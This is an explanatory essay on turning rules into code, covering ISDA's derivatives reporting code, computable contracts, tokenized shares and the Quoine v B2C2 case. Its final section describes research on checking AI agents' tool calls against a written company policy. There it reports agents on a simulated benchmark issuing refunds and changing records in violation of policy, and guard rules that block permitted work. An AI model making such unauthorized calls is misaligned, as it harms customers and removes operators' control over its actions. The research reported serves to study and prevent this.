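The field "Notional amount, Leg 1" depends on which leg comes first, and the critical data elements don't specify this. The insurer might list the fixed leg first, while the bank lists the floating leg first. Both reports would describe the swap correctly, but the fixed rate of 4% would appear on Leg 1 in one report and on Leg 2 in the other. DRR follows an industry guide that sets the order for each type of swap. This works well because either order is fine as long as everyone uses the same one.

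Other fields apply only in some cases. The parties to a swap may send it to a clearing house, which becomes the counterparty to each of them and so protects each against the other's default. The US report has a field for the clearing house, which this rule from the *Modelling Guide*, put into plain words, checks:

```
if       the swap is cleared and the report names a clearing house
then     the clearing house must be the reporting party
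else if  the swap is not cleared, or the parties only intend to clear it
then     the clearing-house field must be empty
```

| Cleared? | Clearing-house field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No, or only intended | Empty | Passes |
| No, or only intended | Filled in | Fails |
| Yes | Names the reporting party | Passes |
| Yes | Names another firm | Fails |
| Yes | Empty | Passes |

The insurer and the bank did not clear their swap, so they must leave the field empty. The last row of the table looks like under-blocking because every cleared swap has a clearing house. Another validation rule may catch the gap, though.

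The law also determines which trades a firm must report and by when. In the *Modelling Guide*, the deadline is a label that produces no executable code, and the rule for whether to report is a placeholder. The guide is partly out of date, but firms that adopted DRR more recently also had to write their own rules about which trades, parties and jurisdictions were in scope. ISDA has since invited bids for a tool to help with this. If the bank's software wrongly treats the swap as out of scope, the violation is a missing report, so DRR has nothing to check and even a perfect encoding of the fields can't prevent it.

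### Coverage, users and acceptance rates

According to ISDA's letter, the code covered nine sets of rules by June 2026: those of Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong, the EU, the UK and two US regulators. ISDA has committed to covering 14 sets across nine jurisdictions, adding Switzerland's rules and further EU and UK rules on securities markets.

Much of the evidence on DRR's performance comes from a report that ISDA (2025) published with the consultancy Capgemini, based on interviews with firms that had adopted DRR. ISDA has an interest in promoting its code, and firms that had a bad experience may never have become adopters. The report names four users: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Banque Pictet and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation. Another 15 firms, including Goldman Sachs, were running trials. According to ISDA (2026), the London Stock Exchange Group added DRR to TradeAgent,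 its trade-processing service, in March 2026.

One bank in the report said 100% of its submissions under Singapore's rules were accepted when it started using the code. Another reported a 98.2% acceptance rate under the revised EU rules. At that rate, a bank that submits a million reports has 18,000 rejected. The report calls these rates notably higher than in earlier projects, but it gives no earlier figures, so it is hard to say how much DRR improved acceptance.

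The interviewees also described savings. One firm reused 92% of its existing DRR code when it implemented the Canadian rules, and some firms said their costs had fallen by up to 50%.

### An accepted report can be false

A trade repository accepts a report if the file has the right format and its values pass the repository's checks. If someone at the bank enters a $50 million swap as $5 million, DRR correctly copies the $5 million into the report, and the repository accepts it because that is a plausible amount for a swap. If the bank's record wrongly describes a cleared swap as uncleared, an empty clearing-house field passes too. Acceptance rates therefore measure form and consistency, and a bank with a 100% rate could still be reporting many trades incorrectly.

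In the EU, the insurer's report would show $50 million, and the mismatch would reveal that one of the two reports was wrong. In the US, usually only one party reports a swap, so the regulator has no second report to compare. Comparing a sample of accepted reports with the signed contracts would test accuracy more directly, much as payslips could have exposed the false debts in Robodebt. The report by ISDA and Capgemini includes no such comparison.

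### When every firm makes the same mistake

Like a single official encoding, shared code keeps firms consistent but can make them all wrong at once. Suppose a rule has one correct and one incorrect interpretation, and each firm has a 10% chance of choosing the incorrect one. If two firms decide independently and report the same trade, their reports have a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% chance of differing and a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of both being wrong. If they use shared code whose developers also have a 10% chance of misreading the rule, their reports will match, but the chance that both are wrong rises to 10%.

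| Two reports of one trade | Separate interpretations | Shared interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 81% | 90% |
| Reports differ | 18% | 0% |
| Both wrong in the same way | 1% | 10% |

On average, 10% of reports are wrong whether firms interpret the rules separately or share code. Most errors from separate interpretations cause a mismatch that someone can investigate. With shared code, no mismatch occurs, and if the developers chose the wrong interpretation, every firm that uses the code files wrong reports.

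In practice, a group of specialists from 20 institutions is probably less likely to misread a rule than a single firm. If the group's chance of misreading it were 2%, the average share of wrong reports would fall by four-fifths. But comparing the two parties' reports would reveal none of the remaining errors.

ISDA tests the code on invented trades that resemble real ones and counts a rule as complete only when the code gives the expected results. Like the tests of Mlang, these tests can catch programming mistakes but may miss a misreading of the law. Examples that a regulator publishes are better evidence, and ISDA tries to add them to its tests.

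A mistake in the common code could also affect reports in more than one country. For instance, the US and EU reports use the same function to identify the reporting party. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs a large trade repository, plans to use DRR to validate its clients' submissions. A firm's incorrect report could then pass validation because the repository's code contained the same mistake as the firm's.

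Some firms run DRR alongside their old software and investigate any differences, but fewer will be able to as they retire that software. Compliance staff can still compare the industry's interpretation with their own, which ISDA's report describes as part of their role. When someone finds an error, ISDA can correct it for every user at once, although firms may also have to correct reports they have already filed.

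### Regulators' involvement

A regulator is better placed than the banks to notice that they have all misread a rule in the same way. UK regulators explored writing reporting rules as code before ISDA released DRR. At an event in November 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England worked with firms to turn a small set of reporting requirements into executable code, and they followed this with pilots involving several large banks. ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting* (2022) describes several such projects by policy-makers.

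One obstacle was that banks define and store their data differently, while code only works on data in the form it was written for. In their 2021 plan for reforming data collection, the UK regulators prioritised common data standards and clearer instructions, leaving executable rules as a possibility for later. DRR deals with part of this problem through the CDM, but each bank still has to translate its own records into that model.

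Canada's regulators are now more directly involved. On August 11, 2026, the CSA (2026), the umbrella body for the provincial and territorial securities regulators, announced changes to the technical manual that defines the fields in Canadian reports. ISDA says that the OSC is reviewing the DRR code for the existing manual and helping to encode the changes, aiming to finish before user testing begins around mid-April 2027.

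The manual shows why such a review could be useful. It borrows some definitions from US and EU rules, but the version from Saskatchewan's regulator, FCAA (2026), says the US definitions apply to every derivative that firms must report in Canada, not just those that count as swaps under US rules. A programmer who reused the American code without noticing this could leave fields blank that Canadian law requires.

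In its letter, ISDA encourages the OSC to publish its reporting requirements as DRR code, so that firms would not have to rely on the industry's interpretation. The OSC's more modest proposal, from March 2026, would put the text of its rules into a structured format that programs can search and process. A lawyer cited in *Machine-readable securities regulation could embed interpretive choices, expert warns* (Singh, 2026) says even this could force regulators to make interpretive choices that they have traditionally left to lawyers and firms.

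Strate, South Africa's only licensed trade repository for derivatives, plans to publish the reporting rules as executable DRR code before reporting begins. Firms will be able to choose whether to use the code.

### AI tools for tracing and drafting the code

In October 2026, ISDA launched the DRR Tracer Agent, which lets users look up any field in a report and see why the code fills it in that way. When ISDA (2026) chose a developer for the tool, it said AI would extract information from working-group minutes and link coding decisions to the rules. This could make shared mistakes easier to find, because a lawyer who did not attend a meeting in 2022 could still read the group's reasons and object to them.

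ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia, announced in *A Financial Markets Revolution* (2026) that ISDA is also developing an agent to review new or amended rules and help convert them into code. O'Malia expects it to reduce the time and cost of keeping up with changes. But the working groups might read each rule less closely if they already have a plausible draft. Firms could guard against this by having a second team interpret the rule before seeing the draft.

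### Why few firms have adopted it

Four users is a small number for an association with more than 1,000 members. Jheeta reported in November that the CDM had struggled with adoption from the start, but that its contributors had become more optimistic because of new uses and AI (*The CDM is useful, so why aren’t more people using it?*, 2026). A month earlier, Jheeta described the niche programming language behind the model and new contributions from JP Morgan that might help more firms adopt it (*JP Morgan retools Isda’s CDM for an AI world*, 2026).

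Cost is another reason. *Barclays Blueprint for Post-trade Plumbing Puts Onus on FMIs*, an older WatersTechnology article, reports that some banks struggled to justify the CDM internally despite projected savings of up to $3 billion a year. The firms that ISDA and Capgemini interviewed took 12 to 21 months to implement DRR fully, and their staff had to learn both the model and the code. They paid for it from budgets for changes that new rules required anyway. A bank that has already updated its own software has less to gain, at least until the rules change again.

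### Does using the code protect a firm from penalties?

More firms would probably adopt DRR if regulators accepted its use as a defence when a report turned out to be wrong. ISDA says the shared interpretation substantially reduces the potential for penalties, which is a claim about how often firms will make mistakes. ISDA's main description of DRR doesn't mention any regulator that accepts such a defence, though this would be a strong selling point.

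ISDA does not accept responsibility either. Its licence says that the code is supplied "as is" and that the user bears the entire risk of its quality and performance (ISDA, 2023). A bank fined because of an error in DRR would therefore have little chance of recovering the money from ISDA.

A regulator might still be lenient towards a bank that had followed a widely reviewed interpretation in good faith. The bank's argument would be stronger if the regulator had reviewed or published the code, but the law on this is unsettled. The law firm Cassels warns that incorrect interpretations in machine-readable rules may raise difficult questions about liability and reliance. ISDA has asked the OSC which version of its rules would prevail if the machine-readable and ordinary texts conflicted. In its account of the Ontario review, ISDA does not say whether the OSC will formally approve the DRR code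 or refrain from penalising firms that rely on it.

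## Contracts and securities that execute their own terms

In a computable contract, the parties write the terms so that a computer can determine or carry out some of them. *Computable Contracts* (Surden, 2012) gives the example of equity options, which firms routinely store as data records instead of written documents. An option to buy 100 shares at $50 each until June 30 fits into a few fields. If the holder tries to exercise it on July 2, a program can compare the dates and reject the attempt without anyone reading a document.

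Surden claims only that computers can make "prima-facie compliance assessments", according to the abstract in Adams Drafting's *Computable Contracts?*, so a person could still overturn the result. Inari explains in *Computable contracts (Surden, 2012)* that assessing compliance means understanding what the parties promised and comparing it with what happened. Storing the promise as data helps a computer with the first step, but the comparison is still hard if the parties deliberately kept a term vague to allow for circumstances they could not foresee.

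Parties to a contract have more freedom than a programmer who encodes a statute. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, notes that modern legal systems let people express an agreement in any language, including a programming language. If the parties agree that the code is the contract, C matches their agreement by definition. C may still differ from L, because the law can strike out a term, such as an excessive interest rate, or add one the parties never mentioned, such as a consumer's right to withdraw from an online purchase.

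### A loan as a table of states and events

Flood and Goodenough (2015), in *Contract as Automaton*, argue that a well-written financial contract is a finite automaton. The automaton for the credit denial letter read tokens, while this one reads events, such as a payment or a missed deadline. It has five parts:

(Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F)

Q is the set of states the relationship can be in, Σ the set of events the contract covers, q₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and returns the next state. Flood and Goodenough use 27 states and 20 events to encode a $1,000 loan that the borrower repays in two instalments, of $550 and $525.

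A smaller version with a single repayment fits in a table. Each cell gives the next state, and a dash means the event changes nothing.

| Current state | Due date arrives | Borrower pays | Day ends unpaid | Lender gives notice | Two days pass after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | Due | – | – | – | – |
| Due | – | Repaid | Late | – | – |
| Late | – | – | – | Notified | – |
| Notified | – | Repaid (cured) | – | – | Default |
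| Default | – | Repaid | – | – | – |

A program can answer some questions about the contract by following the table. If the borrower misses the due date, receives a notice and pays the next day, the loan goes from "due" to "late" to "notified" to "repaid" and never reaches "default". The lender cannot declare a default without giving notice, because a loan can enter "default" only from "notified". The table also shows that the contract covers all 25 combinations of state and event, which is hard to confirm by reading prose.

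One of those answers is odd, because the loan stays late even if the borrower makes the missed payment before the lender gives notice. Flood and Goodenough's full table has the same gap. Under their written contract, a missed payment is a default only if it remains uncured two days after notice, so paying before the notice should presumably prevent a default.

Another error is in the definition of an event. The borrower promises that its assets will exceed its liabilities, and breaking this promise should lead to default. But the event that triggers default is defined as "Borrower's assets exceed its liabilities", so a literal implementation would put every solvent borrower in default. A check of the table's logic would not detect the error, because the transition itself is correct.

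Even with a correct definition, accountants have to value the assets and liabilities before the automaton can receive a yes or no. Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that their method moves much of a contract's ambiguity into the definitions of events, similar to how Catala moves the doubtful words of a tax statute into the input. The automaton stops if either side sues, which sends the dispute to court, or if both agree to a waiver or an amendment. An amendment requires a new automaton.

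Because the loan automaton, like the letter's, keeps no history, a programmer who wanted to charge a fee after the third late payment would have to copy the states for borrowers with no, one and two earlier late payments. Watt, Goodenough and Wong, in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, rewrote the loan in L4, a language closer to the way lawyers write:

```
PARTY  Borrower
MUST   repay first half
ON     5 DAY
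HENCE  Repay second half
LEST   Notify borrower
```

"Hence" introduces what happens if the borrower pays, and "lest" introduces what happens if the borrower doesn't. Each active duty has its own timer, so the programmer doesn't have to write the passing of time as an event. The 2023 version wrongly kept the earlier duties active when a default made the whole debt due at once.

### Insurance rules, with and without code

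Insurance policies suit this treatment because they share a structure. According to Stanford Law School's *Why a Logic Programming Approach Works for Automating Insurance Contracts*, the main questions are whether the policy is in effect, whether the customer has met its continuing conditions, what triggers a payment, what the policy excludes and how much the insurer owes. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, tested language models on a simplified Chubb policy that pays a benefit for hospital stays. In plain words, its rules are roughly:

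```
covered if    the stay was for sickness or accidental injury, and
              the policy was in effect, and
              no exclusion applies

in effect if  the customer signed and paid, and
              nobody has cancelled the policy, and
              the customer confirmed a wellness visit on time,
              or the deadline has not passed

excluded if   the cause arose from skydiving or from
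              military, fire or police service, or
              the patient was 80 or older
```

The researchers asked seven models nine yes-or-no questions about coverage. Five of the models answered the same seven questions correctly in all ten trials. One of the two questions they missed was about a customer who punched his own face to impress his friends, which the answer key treats as neither sickness nor an accident. The other was about a police officer whose son bit him on the ankle, an injury unrelated to police service.

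Kant and colleagues then had the models translate the policy into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. In some runs, an expert also gave the model a list of the facts that every claim would contain.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| Model writes code without guidance | 60% | 63% | 89% |
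| Model writes code from an expert's list of facts | 100% | 73% | 100% |

Writing code without guidance made six of the seven models less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes denied coverage only if a customer was over 80 and had also been injured in an excluded activity. The expert's list fixed most of these problems, but it also made the task easier, because the researchers had already done much of the work of interpreting each story when they translated the test claims into the listed facts.

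On two longer fertility policies, o1's guided code was right 95% and 87% of the time, while the other models scored between 37% and 72%. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably write better code.

In a larger test, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) checked 814 medical procedures against seven health plans and found that code was efficient but not the most accurate option (*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*).

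| Method | Accuracy | Cost of 11,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reads the whole plan | 82% | $38,720 |
| Encoded rules | 87% | $22 |
| GPT-4.1 reads the relevant passages | 92% | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini reads the relevant passages | 94% | $4,840 |

The last three methods also needed a separate program to find the relevant passages, which cost about $2,680 to train. A model wrote the rules. In almost three-quarters of the rules' errors, the model had left out a property of the procedure that mattered, so the wrong rule applied, and in the rest no rule applied. Pokharel and colleagues intend the system to show a human reviewer which rule matched and why, and to leave the decision to the reviewer. Being able to trace the rule may justify losing a few points of accuracy for that purpose, but an insurer that used the system to deny claims automatically would deny some that its policy covers.

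### Stipula and the bicycle dispute

Crafa, Laneve and Sartor designed Stipula, a language for writing contracts as programs (*Pacta sunt servanda*, 2021). The language has constructs for what they see as the main features of a legal contract: agreement, permissions, obligations and violations. A Stipula program can also hold money.

Crafa gives the example of a bicycle rental. The borrower pays twice the rental fee in advance, and the program holds the money and releases a code that unlocks the bicycle. If all goes well, the lender confirms the return and each side gets half. If not, either of them can start a dispute, and control passes to a third party that the contract calls the Authority, which could be a court or an online mediator. Simplified, this part of the program is:

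```
@Using, @Return   Lender or Borrower : dispute(reason)
                  => @Dispute

@Dispute          Authority : verdict(reasons, y)
                      share y of the money -> Lender
                      the rest             -> Borrower
                  => @End
```

Each @ sign is followed by the name of a state and then by who may act in that state. If the fee is €20, the program holds €40. If the borrower returns the bicycle with a bent wheel and the Authority sets y at 0.75, the lender receives €30 and the borrower €10. The program does not need to define "diligent care", because a person decides whether the borrower took it.

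The program enforces a verdict only up to the €40 it holds. If the borrower wrecks a €600 bicycle, the lender has to pursue the other €560 in the ordinary way. The program also sets no deadline for the verdict, so if the Authority never responds, the €40 stays locked up.

Other tools look for faults before anyone signs. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a contract for the sale of a bakery in which the seller, Eva, promises to transfer shares that belong to a bank. Eva could never keep that promise, but the parties could still technically carry out the contract because the buyer can withdraw. The analysis therefore checks whether each promise can be performed as well as whether the contract as a whole can be carried out.

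In the loan table, a program can find a clause that never applies by trying every path, but *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula* (2025) proves that no algorithm can find every such clause in Stipula, even in small fragments of the language. An existing tool finds some of them without false positives. Hähnle and Laneve (2026) translate Stipula contracts into Java so that a verification tool can prove their properties, mainly for contracts that never return to an earlier state.

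### Shares that only eligible investors can receive

The bicycle program controls a deposit. A company can control trading in its shares in a similar way by issuing them as tokens on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. ERC-3643 is a standard for such tokens on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Ordinary tokens can go to anyone, but securities law often limits who may buy a share. When a holder tries to transfer ERC-3643 tokens, the token's program:

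1. checks that nobody has paused the token or frozen either party's wallet;
2. checks that the sender has enough tokens that are not frozen;
3. looks up the recipient's wallet in a registry, finds the identity record linked to it, and checks that the record contains every claim the issuer requires, each signed by a verifier the issuer trusts;
4. runs the issuer's other rules, such as a cap on the number of holders;
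5. moves the tokens if every check passes, and otherwise cancels the whole transaction.

Each legal condition becomes an entry that somebody has to supply. These are examples for shares that a US company sells privately:

| Legal condition | Data the program checks | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is an accredited investor | A signed claim | A verification firm |
| The buyer does not live in an excluded country | A country code | The issuer's agent |
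| The seller has held the shares long enough | A purchase date or a lock on the tokens | The issuer's agent |
| The company stays below a limit on shareholders | A running count | The program |
| No court has frozen the holder's assets | A mark on the wallet | The issuer's agent, after reading the order |

An individual can qualify as an accredited investor with an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years and a reasonable expectation of the same this year. The program checks only the verification firm's signature, not these figures, so it allows the transfer even if the firm accepted a forged tax return. A verified investor could also buy tokens for an ineligible friend under a private agreement, and the ledger would show nothing unusual. Better code could not prevent either case of under-blocking.

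Blocking too many transfers can also break the law. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, an issuer that unreasonably refuses to register a valid transfer is liable for the resulting loss. This could happen if an issuer blocks an eligible buyer whose certificate comes from a firm that isn't on its list. An issuer that rejects every doubtful buyer may therefore owe damages to the seller, which makes refusing riskier for it than falling back on a single safe sentence is for a chatbot operator.

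### Court orders and regulators

Suppose a court awards a husband's shares to his former wife and he refuses to sign the transfer. An agent appointed by the issuer can move the tokens without his signature. A forced transfer skips the issuer's other rules, such as the cap on holders, but the recipient still needs a verified identity. If the wife has none, the agent has to register her first. Agents can also freeze wallets, destroy tokens and restore the holdings of someone who has lost wallet access.

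The program does not check whether a court order exists, so an agent who misreads an order, or a thief who steals the agent's key, can take anyone's shares. The program permits these unlawful transfers by design, because the agent needs the same power to carry out lawful orders. The protection against misuse is mostly conventional, in that the agent is a known firm the owner can sue.

Regulators generally treat tokenized shares like any other shares. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in January 2026 that putting a security on a blockchain does not change how the securities laws apply to it. In a July 2025 speech, the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the SEC might require a token standard with compliance features, such as ERC-3643, in return for an exemption from some of its rules. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets excludes tokens that count as financial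 instruments, so ordinary securities law covers them. Since March 2023 the EU has also run a pilot scheme that lets approved firms trade and settle such tokens under lighter rules.

The token check helps an issuer comply but doesn't settle whether it has complied. A US company that advertises a private offering to the public must take reasonable steps to verify that every buyer is accredited. A signed claim that a buyer is accredited is good evidence only if the steps taken to verify it were reasonable, and a court or the SEC would judge that afterwards.

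### Quoine v B2C2

In a Singapore case, programs carried out trades that nobody would have agreed to in person. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using an algorithm. On April 19, 2017, a mistake in updating Quoine's systems cut off the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

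The only offers left were B2C2's. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the algorithm lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what they were worth. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, pointing out that the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible.

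Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. A court can set aside a contract if one side was fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other knew. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened. The Court of Appeal decided in February 2020 that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had not expected anyone to accept it by mistake. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract.

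One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether an honest trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view the answer was obviously yes, so Quoine could have reversed the trades. His approach restores some of the review that people would have provided had they made the trades themselves, while the majority's gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand.

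The majority's approach depends on being able to trace the output to the programmer's choices. The programs in this case were deterministic, so they always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The trial judge left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

Other communities have reversed automatic transactions without a court. Crafa describes the attack on TheDAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Under the principle that "code is law", the attacker had only used a feature of the contract. But so much money was at stake that few people were willing to treat a security flaw as something they had agreed to, and most of the network adopted a new version of the ledger that undid the loss.

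### Waiver and renegotiation

Automatic execution saves money on monitoring and lawsuits. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) compares it to self-help, like a lender repossessing a car without going to court first, and argues that courts should generally allow it. The article distinguishes strong from weak smart contracts by how much it costs to revoke or modify them. In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), Sklaroff doubts the promised savings and points out that people had similar hopes for electronic data interchange, a contracting technology from the 1970s.

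A rough calculation shows when automation pays. Suppose it saves s on each contract, that a share p of contracts later need a change the code doesn't allow for, and that each of those changes costs an extra c. Automation is worthwhile if

s > p × c

If self-execution saves $20 per contract and each change costs $500, it breaks even when 4% of contracts need a change. Very few options that expire in a month will need one, but many ten-year supply contracts will.

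The programmer's choice of which steps to automate also affects whether a creditor can overlook a missed deadline. In Flood and Goodenough's loan, nothing happens after a missed payment until the lender gives notice, so a lender who hears that the borrower's payroll is two days late can wait. In a magazine subscription that Crafa wrote in Stipula, the program gives the customer's deposit to the publisher and ends the contract if the fee is a month late. A publisher who wanted to be lenient would have to refund the deposit and start again.

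Informal leniency is another problem because the code has no record of it. *Smart Contracts as Techno-Legal Regulation* notes that the real relationship between the parties often diverges from the recorded state of their agreement. If a lender tells a borrower by phone to take another week, a court might hold the lender to that promise even though the program shows a default. The error can also spread to other loans, because many have a cross-default clause, which puts a borrower in default on one loan for defaulting on another. A program that read the first loan's status could demand repayment of the second before anyone raised the extension.

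In one Stipula pattern, either party can propose ending the contract, and it stops if the other agrees within a day. The Authority then takes charge of any money the program holds. *Legal Contracts amending with Stipula* (Laneve, Parenti and Sartor) extends the language so that parties can replace clauses while the contract is running, for instance after a disaster or when performance has become far more expensive than expected.

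Those features work when both sides agree or the programmer has given somebody the power to intervene. Good faith is harder to provide for, because it often requires a party not to use a power that the contract gives it. A lender might send its notice on a Friday evening, knowing that the borrower's bank is closed until Monday and the two days will run out on Sunday. The loan table moves to "default" on schedule. A court could find that the lender had acted in bad faith, but only after the program had declared the default.

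## AI agents whose actions are checked against a written policy

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are functions that read or change other systems. To refund a shop's customer, the model generates a tool call, a short text with the tool's name and its arguments, such as the order number and the account to pay. A tool call is a generated output like a credit letter, but it takes effect as soon as the program that runs the agent executes it. The shop may never recover money sent to the wrong account, so any check has to happen before execution.

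Masking tokens can ensure that a tool call to issue a refund is well formed, but not that the policy permits the refund. That depends on the order's record and what the customer agreed to, which the text of the call doesn't include.

Much of the research on such checks uses τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agent receives a company policy in ordinary English and a set of tools, and a language model usually plays the customer. The score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the correct state.

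### From a policy sentence to a refused refund

The shop's policy requires the refund for a returned item to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Most systems enforce a sentence like this in four steps:

1. Before the agent serves anyone, a language model or a programmer translates the sentence into a formal condition, and a person usually reviews it.
2. When the agent proposes a call, a program intercepts it and looks up the current records.
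3. The program evaluates the condition, using the call's arguments and those records.
4. If every applicable rule holds, the program executes the call. Otherwise it refuses and tells the agent which rule failed.

Together with a few related rules from the same policy, the condition looks roughly like this:

```
allow return(order, items, refund_to) only if
    the customer has proved their identity and owns the order, and
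    order.status = "delivered", and
    ( refund_to = order.payment_method, or
      refund_to is a gift card on the customer's account ), and
    the customer has confirmed this exact return
```

Suppose Maria paid for a lamp with her Visa card, wants to return it, and asks for the refund to go to her new Mastercard. She confirms the details, and the agent proposes the refund call.

| Proposed refund | Her order, delivered | Permitted destination | Confirmed | Result |
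|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the Mastercard | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| To the Visa, without asking her again | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| To the Visa, after she agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Executed |

The second refusal applies a rule from LeanGuard, one of the systems described below, that a confirmation covers only the exact details the customer saw. The program takes the payment method from the database, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by saying that Maria paid with the Mastercard.

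*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for cancelled orders, which compares the refund's destination with the source of the payment before the cancellation goes through. It has no exception for gift cards, so a programmer who reused it for returns would block some returns that the policy allows.

### LeanGuard's results

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, encoded the parts of the three τ²-bench policies that a program can enforce on tool calls. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The rules consist of permits (p), requirements (r) and prohibitions (f), and LeanGuard decides each call by the formula

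allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

At least one permit must cover the call, every requirement must hold, no prohibition may apply, and the program must be able to evaluate all of these rules. The last condition matters when a record is missing. Without it, a program enforcing a rule against refunding cancelled orders might allow a refund because it found no record of a cancellation.

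Sankar and colleagues ran five small and medium-sized Qwen models on 278 tasks each, with three arrangements:

| | No LeanGuard | LeanGuard, refusal only | LeanGuard, refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The figure of 33 is a minimum because the recordings don't show whether a customer had properly confirmed each action. The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard enforces the same rules that define a forbidden call. The zeros therefore confirm that the program works, but not that the agents complied with the written policy.

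The drop in completed tasks was statistically significant when LeanGuard gave no reasons (p = 0.007), but not when it gave them (p = 0.21). The completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points in the shop, though small gains for the airline and the phone company partly offset this in the average. Over-blocking may explain some of the shop's fall. Two of the 45 rules are stricter than the written policy, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped.

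Giving agents reasons for refusals also helped them recover. They later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% when they received only a refusal. The policy forbade many of the other refused actions outright.

LeanGuard can also search for a similar call and prove that the rules permit it. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, and 64 of those alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method, as in Maria's case. The proof would show that the policy permits a refund to her Visa, but she might prefer a gift card.

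### How many changes does one "yes" cover?

The shop and the airline require their agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing a record. Suppose an agent lists two changes to a booking, the customer answers "yes", and the agent makes both. The agent has complied if one "yes" covers both changes, but the second change is a violation if each needs its own confirmation.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted violations under both readings. Their system uses a language model to extract rules from the policy and a program to repair or discard defective ones. It then decides each call using the remaining rules, without using a model again. To avoid grading NOMOS with its own rules, they wrote separate rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. The table gives the share of record-changing calls that broke one of these handwritten rules.

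| | Separate "yes" for each change | One "yes" for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, without NOMOS | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, with NOMOS | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Shop, without NOMOS | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Shop, with NOMOS | 6.9% | 5.3% |

NOMOS greatly reduced violations under both the strict and the lenient reading, but the choice of reading changed the measured size of the original problem by about half. It also affected whether NOMOS seemed useful in the shop. The share of tasks that agents completed there without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% under the strict reading, but only from 47.1% to 47.8% under the lenient one, which could easily be chance.

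In the airline test, the agent also made far fewer changes with NOMOS (116) than without it (353). It still completed somewhat more tasks with NOMOS (47.6% against 39.2%), probably because many of the changes NOMOS stopped would have left the database in the wrong state.

### What the proofs cover

Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history of calls, LeanGuard permits a new call only if it satisfies the formal policy. The guarantee holds only if the records are accurate and every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard. It doesn't cover the translation of the written policy into the formal one. A language model drafted that translation, and people corrected it.

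Bhat and colleagues reduce how much people have to check. In one version of their system, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the code that checks calls, then a Lean proof that the code matches the specification. A person only has to compare the specification with the policy. As with Catala's compiler, the proof can't catch a mismatch between those two.

A program can easily find some translation mistakes. The shop's policy tells the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start of the conversation. In one draft, NOMOS's language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that look up customers to identify them, so no conversation could have continued. NOMOS detects such a deadlock by comparing the rule with the list of tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks, 8 of 14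 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

Mistakes about meaning are harder to find. The phone company's policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before asking the customer to pay it, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

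Replaying successful conversations works less well for missing rules, because nothing in those conversations looks wrong. NOMOS's rules for the shop do not cover where refunds may go, so its check would have allowed Maria's refund to the Mastercard. This omission and one other accounted for 21 of the shop's 40 remaining violations.

A second set of rules doesn't always help either. The airline lets passengers with a basic economy booking upgrade the cabin but not change the flights. NOMOS refused both. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so the refusals were correct according to those rules. Yu and colleagues discovered the problem only when they had another model review the refusals and then checked the policy.

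### Rules about earlier and later actions

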